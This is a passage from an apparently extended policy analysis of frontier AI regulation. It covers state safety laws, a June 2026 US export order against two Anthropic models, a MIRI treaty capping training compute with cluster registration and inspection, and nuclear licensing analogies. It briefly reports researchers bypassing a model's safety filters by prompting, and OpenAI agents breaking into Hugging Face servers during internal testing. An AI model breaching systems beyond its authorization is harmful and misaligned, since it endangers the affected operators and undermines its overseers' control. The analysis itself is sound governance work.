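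California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a reasonable aim, but a company that can spend $280 million on one training run can afford a safety team. The legislators also asked the Department of Technology to ensure that the definition of a large developer fits "well-resourced" companies, and a test based on spending would do that better than one based on revenue.

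### A landlord that trains nothing

None of the three laws applies to Crusoe at Abilene, or to Oracle unless it trains a frontier model of its own. This makes sense for testing, since neither company could test a tenant's model alone. Developers also keep their duties when a data center changes tenants, as they do under the EU AI Act. New York's law covers models deployed in the state as well as those developed there, so it can apply to a model trained in Texas.

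None of the three laws requires data center landlords to keep customer records, even though those records could reveal that a developer had trained a frontier model without telling anyone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording might unintentionally cover companies that only rent out computing hardware, because it counts spending on "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced models. Oracle's order of about $40 billion of chips for OpenAI could arguably qualify, which would make Oracle a frontier developer even though it has no model to report on. Drafters could fix this by excluding such companies and giving them a separate duty to keep customer records.

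### A model that stays inside the company

A developer might use its strongest model only for its own research, which may put the model outside the EU AI Act. The state laws cover internal use more clearly. A large developer's framework must address it, and every three months the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois allow one only if the agency agrees.

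The public may still learn nothing about the model, because a developer must publish a report only once it makes the model available to someone else. New York's law would not cover a model trained in Texas and used only in a California office.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see coverage of internal use as a strength of regulating companies. If a developer uses a private model to trade on financial markets, for example, the danger depends partly on the developer's staff and other systems. They are right that tests of the model alone would miss some of this danger. But SB 1047, their example of a law based on models, would have been stricter on internal use than any of the three state laws. It would have required an assessment before any use beyond training and testing, and banned the use if the risk was unreasonable. A law based on models can therefore cover internal use, as long as its duties don't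 depend on a release.

### Evasion and smaller developers

A company could try to stay below a spending or revenue limit by splitting into subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long dealt with this tactic, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. The state laws already add up the revenue of companies under common control. They would not add a big investor's revenue to a startup's if the investor supplies the startup's money and chips but doesn't control it.

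Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that the companies that built those models might be too small or too numerous to supervise. They admit that they have no very good answer. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules because new dangers are likely to appear at those developers first.

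Finance had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when a large share of American lending had moved to companies that were not banks and escaped most bank rules. In AI, the equivalent might be a small company that removes the safeguards from a published frontier model. Such a company would use far too little compute to take on a developer's duties in any of the three states, as in the EU. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may eventually pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

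## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

California, New York and Illinois let a developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2026 the federal government overrode Anthropic's decision to release two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company to get a license before any foreigner used either one, and that night Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide.

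### A voluntary review, then an order

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls these models "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking skills. A developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it, then help them choose the "trusted partners" who may use it early. Under one clause, the order does not authorize any mandatory license.

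A company can usually calculate its compute, revenue or megawatts in advance, but this trigger is an ability, so a developer cannot be sure its model qualifies until officials have tested it. Because the test measures only hacking, it would apparently miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses. Trump's order partly avoids the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in such triggers, because the government tests for the dangerous ability itself, but it tests only models that developers choose to submit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same gap and adds that the review period may be too short to identify the risks.

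Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has filters that block most hacking requests. Mythos has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic worked with testers from the government, a British institute and private firms, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

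Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's filters by prompting the finished model. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its compute providers, but it could not have found the flaw from its billing records.

Anthropic received Commerce's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not describe the danger in detail. A "foreign person" can be someone living in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order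 also barred some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the letter, which also covered those organizations' foreign employees.

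On June 30 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists what Anthropic had promised in return:

- to look for security risks and report them;
- to work with the government on how it releases current and future models;
- to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

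Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. So while an export ban was in force, Anthropic accepted duties covering its future models, although Trump's order had presented much the same cooperation as voluntary.

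### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also privately notify one company that certain sales now need a license, using an "is informed" letter. Officials have sent such letters fairly often about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

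Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of a 2018 export control law, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

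Neither provision fits the order well. The first is part of a statute that also provides for public notice and consultation between agencies. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. The second provision concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to people elsewhere, such as a software engineer in Toronto.

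Treating a model as the controlled item was also new. The control BIS wrote in 2025 but never enforced covered a model's weights. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos was needed to develop, produce or use.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, separated three things that Commerce might be trying to control in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter became public:

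| Controlled item | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with, for example, a cyberattack | The letter did not mention particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated remote use as a service |

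The third reading matches what Lutnick ordered. It conflicts with BIS's older advice on remote use, which is still on the bureau's website. The House also evidently saw a gap in the law when it passed the Remote Access Security Act.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an export inside the United States happens only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. A Fable user gets answers to requests without seeing the weights or the code. The regulations even exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

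Commerce's best reply involves distillation. A foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so a user with enough patience does take some of the technology home. The essay answers that reconstructing source code is a similar kind of laborious extraction, and the law does not treat that possibility as a release. I would not lean on the comparison too heavily: -

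 distillation works well enough that Anthropic has publicly accused Chinese developers of it.

Rozenshtein thought Commerce's authority was at least plausible on its face, but the Harvard essay calls the claim about release "a considerable stretch". BIS avoided the question in its November rule on renting chips abroad.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The first challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds software for lawyers. All of its developers except its founder work in Canada. The company sued on June 23 and asked the court to suspend the order at once. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority and that Fable's answers were "informational materials," which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

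The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), a sworn statement that Legion's founder later gave in a different lawsuit, confirms the sequence. So no court has decided whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce could send another letter on the same theory. A customer could sue again, but an order that lasts eighteen days may well end before a judge rules on it.

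Anthropic never sued, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. That is probably sound advice for a company with a product offline, but such a company also has the strongest interest in a ruling and the least time to wait for one.

### Acting on a finished model

The officials who approved the Abilene campus in 2021 knew its acreage and power capacity, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department had a demonstration on the model itself and could try the same requests on competing models.

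The evidence still didn't settle how serious the problem was. According to Rozenshtein, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the findings were minor and that other public models could do the same things. Its later tests supported this, and it reports that Commerce's own AI testing center found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

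Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others have since proposed a common scale for such findings. It would score how much new ability a workaround gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily it can be discovered. If officials adopted such a scale, they would find it harder to block one company's model while leaving a similar one on sale.

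The order came three days after the release, but people were already relying on Fable. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Rothrock learned of the order when Fable stopped working during a job, with four large projects under way. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable, but if it had, its customers could have lost the software during lawsuits with court deadlines. Rothrock explains that switching to another model sets a project back by weeks because engineers adjust their instructions and tests to a particular model's behavior. More than 100 security researchers also objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

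The order did not restrict data centers. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and the letter did not stop the company from using the same chips to serve them or to train a successor. The restriction applied to the two models on every cloud that offered them, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by moving them to another data center. A construction ban has roughly the opposite effect, since it stops new data centers but leaves every released model in use.

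As with a recall under the EU AI Act, though, the order could work only because Anthropic had kept the weights private.

Export law also divided users by nationality rather than by risk. The letter restricted foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. It may be able to next time. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' nationality.

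OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a short list of approved partners. Other companies had to wait, but because none of them had yet built a product on the model, acting before release disrupted users less. Officials had not published any criteria for the request.

### Seven pages that outsiders cannot read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the review framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not describe the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. The next day, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

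People who attended or heard about the briefings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a model is covered if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". Open-weight models are exempt, though *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering adding them. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw open-weight models after release.

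Developers outside the briefings cannot read the rules they would be volunteering to follow. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that these companies will not take part because they know too little about the process.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the group is seeking the procedures, the participants and the legal authority, not the classified test. The complaint also quotes a White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but saw no need to "broadcast" it.

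The government answered on October 30 by withholding everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. It did provide an index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
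| Draft executive order discussing legal authority, May 24 | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming approved partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The government now argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which seems hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November. The index shows that officials were still sending companies the names of approved partners in mid-September, so they were deciding which customers could use a model early as well as reviewing the model itself.

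In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers examined Fable before its release. If developers had to withhold a model from British testers during the American review, the testers would have less time to find problems before launch.

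### Should Congress license releases?

Trump's order lets developers refuse a review, but they had seen from the June letter what Commerce could do to a model it distrusted. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". On that view, officials already use a licensing power, and a licensing law would mostly add published standards and a right of appeal.

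Anthropic supports such a law and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Shortly before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic has an interest here, because a large company can absorb the cost of an approval process more easily than a new competitor can. But Rothrock, whose company is tiny, also prefers published rules, arguing that a business can plan around strict rules as long as it can read them.

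Supporters disagree about who should run the system. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that the public can question its decisions. She objects to leaving the job "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). But the intelligence agencies probably know more about hacking, and a civilian regulator would still need their help with classified tests.

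Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues from the other side that the current arrangement is becoming a secret licensing regime "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policies. A statute would address the secrecy but not the burden. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a 30-day review of each could take up much of the time before the next release. Delay also gives security teams less time with a tool they could use to repair their own systems.

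Congress would also have to define what counts as safe enough. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to workarounds, so a license that required full resistance would stop every release. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that a standard of perfect control may rule out useful frontier models. A regulator could ask whether a model gives attackers much more help than they can already get elsewhere. That test is workable, but it becomes looser with each release, because a series of models could all pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger grew a great deal.

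A licensing law would probably face a free-speech challenge too, at least over the text that models produce. Clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court would make the law more likely to survive that challenge, and they would also have helped Anthropic and Legion in June.

A release license protects users by letting officials act before anyone depends on the model. Release is also the last chance to stop an open-weight model. But some harm happens earlier. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were still in internal testing, and about 700 AI agents took part, according to an outside investigation that Protect Democracy cites. OpenAI would not have needed a release license to run those tests.

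## A proposed treaty that registers clusters and caps training

A rule has to apply before or during training to prevent harm from a model that is still in testing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that would restrict training far more strictly than any existing AI law. Its researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the United States and China ban large training runs and bring other countries into the ban. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

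The ban applies to models, but inspectors would enforce it in data centers by monitoring almost every sizable cluster of AI chips.

### The limits on training

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |

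The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and crossing those thresholds only brings extra duties. A training run at the cap costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute as the cap would allow. Developers could keep running existing models, but they could not train new ones above the cap.

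Like the EU and California, MIRI uses compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities, although nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this uncertainty to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard.

For a run between the two limits, the developer would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and an international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and could pause the run. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets a developer continue after sending a notice.

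### Why sixteen chips

Nobody can work out from a model's weights alone how much compute went into training it, and a developer that broke the ban would be unlikely to show inspectors the model, so inspectors would have to look at the chips. The treaty requires governments to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that threshold.

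The authors assume that a developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and averages half of that speed. Each chip then performs about 10^15 operations a second, and sixteen need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22. The same sum gives these times for other clusters:

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
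|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

If governments left clusters of 1,000 chips unregistered, a developer could use one to break the ban in under two weeks. With 16 chips, it would need two years, or about five at the slower 16-bit speed assumed earlier for Abilene. A developer with 16 chips could still pass the lower limit in just over a week without reporting the run. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

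Small clusters are hard to find, however. The authors expect intelligence agencies to locate data centers with 10,000 H100s from their size and power use, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. MIRI admits that governments probably can't monitor clusters of 16 reliably. To find a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips, governments would depend mostly on sales records and whistleblowers, and the cluster might pass the training cap in only a month or two.

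### What would happen to existing data centers

Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

An appendix sets out a slower schedule than the treaty's 120 days. Governments would find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding the smallest could take two years. This is probably more realistic, although it gives anyone who wants to cheat time to hide chips.

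Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, if their owners installed the required monitoring and security. Governments would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into monitored buildings, and the owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners for any property it took.

Abilene would go on the register on the first day. Crusoe and its partners could keep the buildings, Oracle could keep the chips, and OpenAI could keep serving its existing models from them. But at full size the campus could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes, so inspectors would need to confirm that nobody was training there. If Microsoft took over the space from OpenAI, the site would stay on the register and Microsoft would face the same ban.

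The treaty would remove one of the main reasons to build another data center like the one in Abilene, though it wouldn't forbid building one. Anthropic could use the capacity it has ordered for 2028 and later to serve existing models and train small ones, but it might not need all of that capacity.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would start with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which needs much faster links than serving users does. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The hope is that monitoring devices inside chips will eventually replace some of the inspectors.

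The operator would also declare what its chips had been doing, and the technical body could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a version that engineers could add quickly to existing data centers. Devices on the network would record traffic. Each side would then repeat the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two sides would compare results confidentially.

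If an operator declares that a cluster spent a day answering users' questions with a known model, inspectors can rerun a random sample of those questions. If they get the same answers, the cluster probably did that work. They can also estimate how long the full day's work should have taken, and an estimate well short of a day would suggest that the chips had also been doing something else. The method works only for chips that inspectors know about, so it depends on a complete register.

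A country that suspected a secret site in another country could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The veto is a serious weakness, even though the drafters expect both countries to keep spying on each other and a refusal would itself be informative.

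### Keeping the limits from becoming outdated

New chips would soon make the register incomplete, so the treaty would also monitor chip factories and track each AI chip until it was installed in a registered cluster. This is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

Better training methods would be harder to contain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP using about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in 27 days. A later MIRI analysis suggests that the rate might be as high as sixtyfold a year, in which case, after one year, the same chips could match the model in 12 days.

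The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. To enforce this, governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The authors dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because without these limits inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

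A country could also require safety rules in exchange for access to chips, without banning large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that each country regulate its own developers, starting with models above 10^26 FLOP. The rules might require a risk assessment before training, security against theft, audits of the largest data centers and independent tests before release. An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's regulatory system.

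Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that make advanced chips would refuse to sell large quantities to any country without a certified system. A government could likewise deny large quantities to a domestic company that rejected oversight. The condition would apply at the time of purchase, usually after a data center is financed and before its first training run.

| | MIRI's treaty | Belfield's proposal |
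|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with few exceptions | Allowed, with safety duties above 10^26 |
| Which clusters inspectors would visit | Nearly all above 16 H100s | Only the largest |
| Essential members | The United States and China | The United States and allies in the chip supply chain |
| Existing chips | Monitored, or switched off | Left in use even if the country stays outside |

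Belfield argues that countries would have a lasting reason to comply because old chips fall behind within a few years. That incentive is strong for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but weaker for one that wants to complete a single dangerous training run. The 35,000 chips that the US approved for Abu Dhabi could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, without another shipment.

Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, might look unfair because only some countries would be allowed to have the chips, and could increase tension with China. But the agreement offers China a way to regain access to the chips, if other countries could verify that it was complying.

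### Are the costs too high?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would keep existing models available and allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the losses. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller will reasonably conclude that a ban that could last decades is not worth those losses.

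Another objection is that a short pause might be enough, because AI could do the remaining safety research. The authors reply that early systems may not be good enough at the work, and that humans may not be able to trust the results. They would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early if the problem proves easier than they expect.

The treaty might also come too late. Its authors judged in August 2025 that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence, so its inspectors would mainly look for training. But OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while running, and a treaty signed in 2027 would leave such models in use. The authors foresaw that governments might then also have to monitor how people use models, which would be harder and more invasive.

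### Foreign inspectors and trade secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, points out that whether AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether countries can verify compliance. MIRI proposes extensive inspections, which would put Chinese officials in American data centers and American officials in Chinese ones. MIRI admits that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argues that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give unmatched power to one to ten people.

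The proposal cites as a precedent American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless federal inspectors are present, but those inspectors don't work for a rival power. Arms control is a closer comparison. Inspectors from the United States and the Soviet successor states made hundreds of visits under a 1991 nuclear treaty, though they visited military sites rather than the premises of competing companies.

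Military and intelligence data centers could receive less intrusive checks under MIRI's treaty. That might persuade governments to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites.

Companies would worry that inspections could expose their secrets. Belfield notes that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty in the 1990s for this reason. Belfield suggests examining only randomly chosen chips or racks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also calls for ways to verify claims about AI systems without exposing proprietary information.

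MIRI's treaty would let inspectors view training data only under supervision. It would also require their access to be logged and forbid them to take any data away. But the technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received. The secrets in the approved training runs might not be worth much, because those runs would be small and use known methods. The weights of existing frontier models would be worth much more, and inspectors would work near the machines that held them.

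### Countries that refuse

If some countries stayed out, the most cautious developers would stop while others continued. MIRI acknowledges this danger. To encourage countries to join, its treaty would let members buy chips and use shared computing clusters. Countries outside would lose access to new chips and might face economic sanctions and import bans on their AI services. As a last resort, the treaty would permit cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility where someone was trying to build superintelligence.

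Denying chips should work against most countries, because they cannot make advanced ones, but it would work less well against a country that already had a large stock. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters, but the paper cites North Korea, which left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The threat of force would be least credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and either could block the council's decisions.

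MIRI's *Summary* (2026) responds to doubts about political will by noting that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis. It also suggests smaller steps toward the treaty. The two countries would first track their own AI chips and later warn each other of major training runs. The reports under Biden's 2023 order would have given the United States much of the information it needs for both steps.

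## Nuclear plants and vaccine factories: separate licenses for building, operation and product

Civilian nuclear power is a closer match for the timing problem at Abilene than nuclear arms control, which drafters of AI treaties look to as a model. American regulators have spent seventy years deciding when a company building a reactor should learn whether it may operate the plant. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with factories for vaccines and other biological drugs, which companies sometimes built before knowing whether the drug worked.

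### Permission to build, then permission to run

The Atomic Energy Commission issued the original reactor licensing rules, called Part 50, in 1956, according to its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains the two licensing steps under these rules.

A company first applies for a construction permit. It submits a proposed design, data about the site, and an analysis of how the plant would behave in various accidents. An independent committee of advisers reviews the application, and a board of one lawyer and two technical specialists must hold a public hearing. The permit allows the company to build the plant but not to run it. Later the company applies for an operating license and submits the final design and its emergency procedures. This time the board holds a hearing only if someone with an interest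 in the outcome requests one.

Splitting the decision let companies start building before they had finished the design, but they could spend billions of dollars without knowing whether they would get a license to operate. *Nuclear Licensing* (Lochbaum 2014) points out that each step was a legal process that opponents could use. Even so, 98% of the nuclear plants operating in the United States got their licenses this way, according to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*.

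### Shoreham

The best-known failure was Shoreham, on Long Island in New York. The Long Island Lighting Company first expected to pay $65 million for the plant, but the final cost was nearly $5.5 billion, about 85 times as much, according to the Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*. The plant was ready in 1984 and could produce 809 megawatts, about four times the capacity of the first two buildings at Abilene. It ran at 5% power but never supplied customers (American Nuclear Society, *Showdown at Shoreham*).

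The main obstacle was evacuation after an accident. Time reported that the surrounding communities would not accept LILCO's evacuation plan, and Governor Mario Cuomo was determined to keep the plant closed. LILCO agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar.

The NRC never refused the license, and issued one six weeks after the sale agreement, which a New York newspaper compared to "a bon voyage party for the Titanic", according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. Local and state politicians made the refusal that mattered. They had no power to license a reactor, but an evacuation would need their cooperation.

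LILCO put the cost of building the plant at $5.6 billion and reported another $965 million in decommissioning, closure and property costs, according to the New York State Comptroller. The total is about $6.6 billion. The state agency that took over the site looked for other uses, but by August 1995 had not found one that the public accepted.

It was clear before the reactor was finished that Long Island has few roads out. But federal rules on emergency planning became much stricter only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when LILCO had been building for years. LILCO therefore had to meet the new rules on a site it had chosen under the old ones.

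### Settling more before construction

Companies worried about spending heavily on a plant and then failing to get an operating license. The NRC created the combined license in response, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association. The process, called Part 52, dates from 1989 and also lets a company get a site or reactor design approved separately, years before it applies to build.

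| Decision | What the applicant must describe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | The site and a preliminary design | The final design, and permission to operate |
| Operating license | The final design, operating procedures and emergency plans | Only continuing supervision |
| Early site permit | The site, and limits that any reactor there must respect | Which reactor to build |
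| Design certification | An essentially complete reactor | Where to build it |
| Combined license | Nearly everything an operating license requires, plus the tests that the finished plant must pass | Whether the plant passes them |

With a combined license, the company and the NRC agree before construction on inspections and tests, and on the results that count as a pass. The NRC must confirm those results before the plant can operate. It publishes a notice at least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel. Opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has not met or will not meet the agreed criteria, and they can't reopen the choice of site.

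The early site permit is the nearest nuclear equivalent of the 2021 approval at Abilene, because the applicant doesn't have to choose a reactor design. The applicant must still state how many reactors it plans, their general type and power, and the maximum amount of radioactive material they would discharge. These limits are useful because less radioactive material means less danger to the neighbors. An AI builder could likewise state the maximum computing power of its campus, but that figure would be a much poorer measure of danger, because the same machines can train harmless or dangerous models.

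### Vogtle

By 2017 the NRC had granted combined licenses to six projects, including the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to an archived copy of NRC's *New Reactors*. Vogtle received its licenses in 2012, and its two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. According to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, they are the only reactors approved under the 1989 process that have reached commercial operation.

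Vogtle was completed under a combined license and allowed to run, but the license did not make construction cheap. Beyond Nuclear's *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, by a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports that the cost more than doubled from the original estimate of $14 billion. In South Carolina, the owners of a project with the same kind of license abandoned two reactors after spending nearly $10 billion. Combined licenses reduce the risk that regulators will refuse permission late in a project, but a company can still run out of money or give up.

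Settling the design early also makes it harder to change. The NRC can alter a certified design only if the design breaks the rules that applied at certification, or if public safety requires the change. Builders face restrictions on departing from a certified design too. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal, would give builders more flexibility and limit the changes the NRC can demand.

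The same proposal would let a company start building as soon as the NRC formally accepts its application for review, subject to safety, security and environmental conditions. This would make building a reactor a little more like building a data center, where companies often commit money before regulators know much about the project.

### A rule for reactors that don't exist yet

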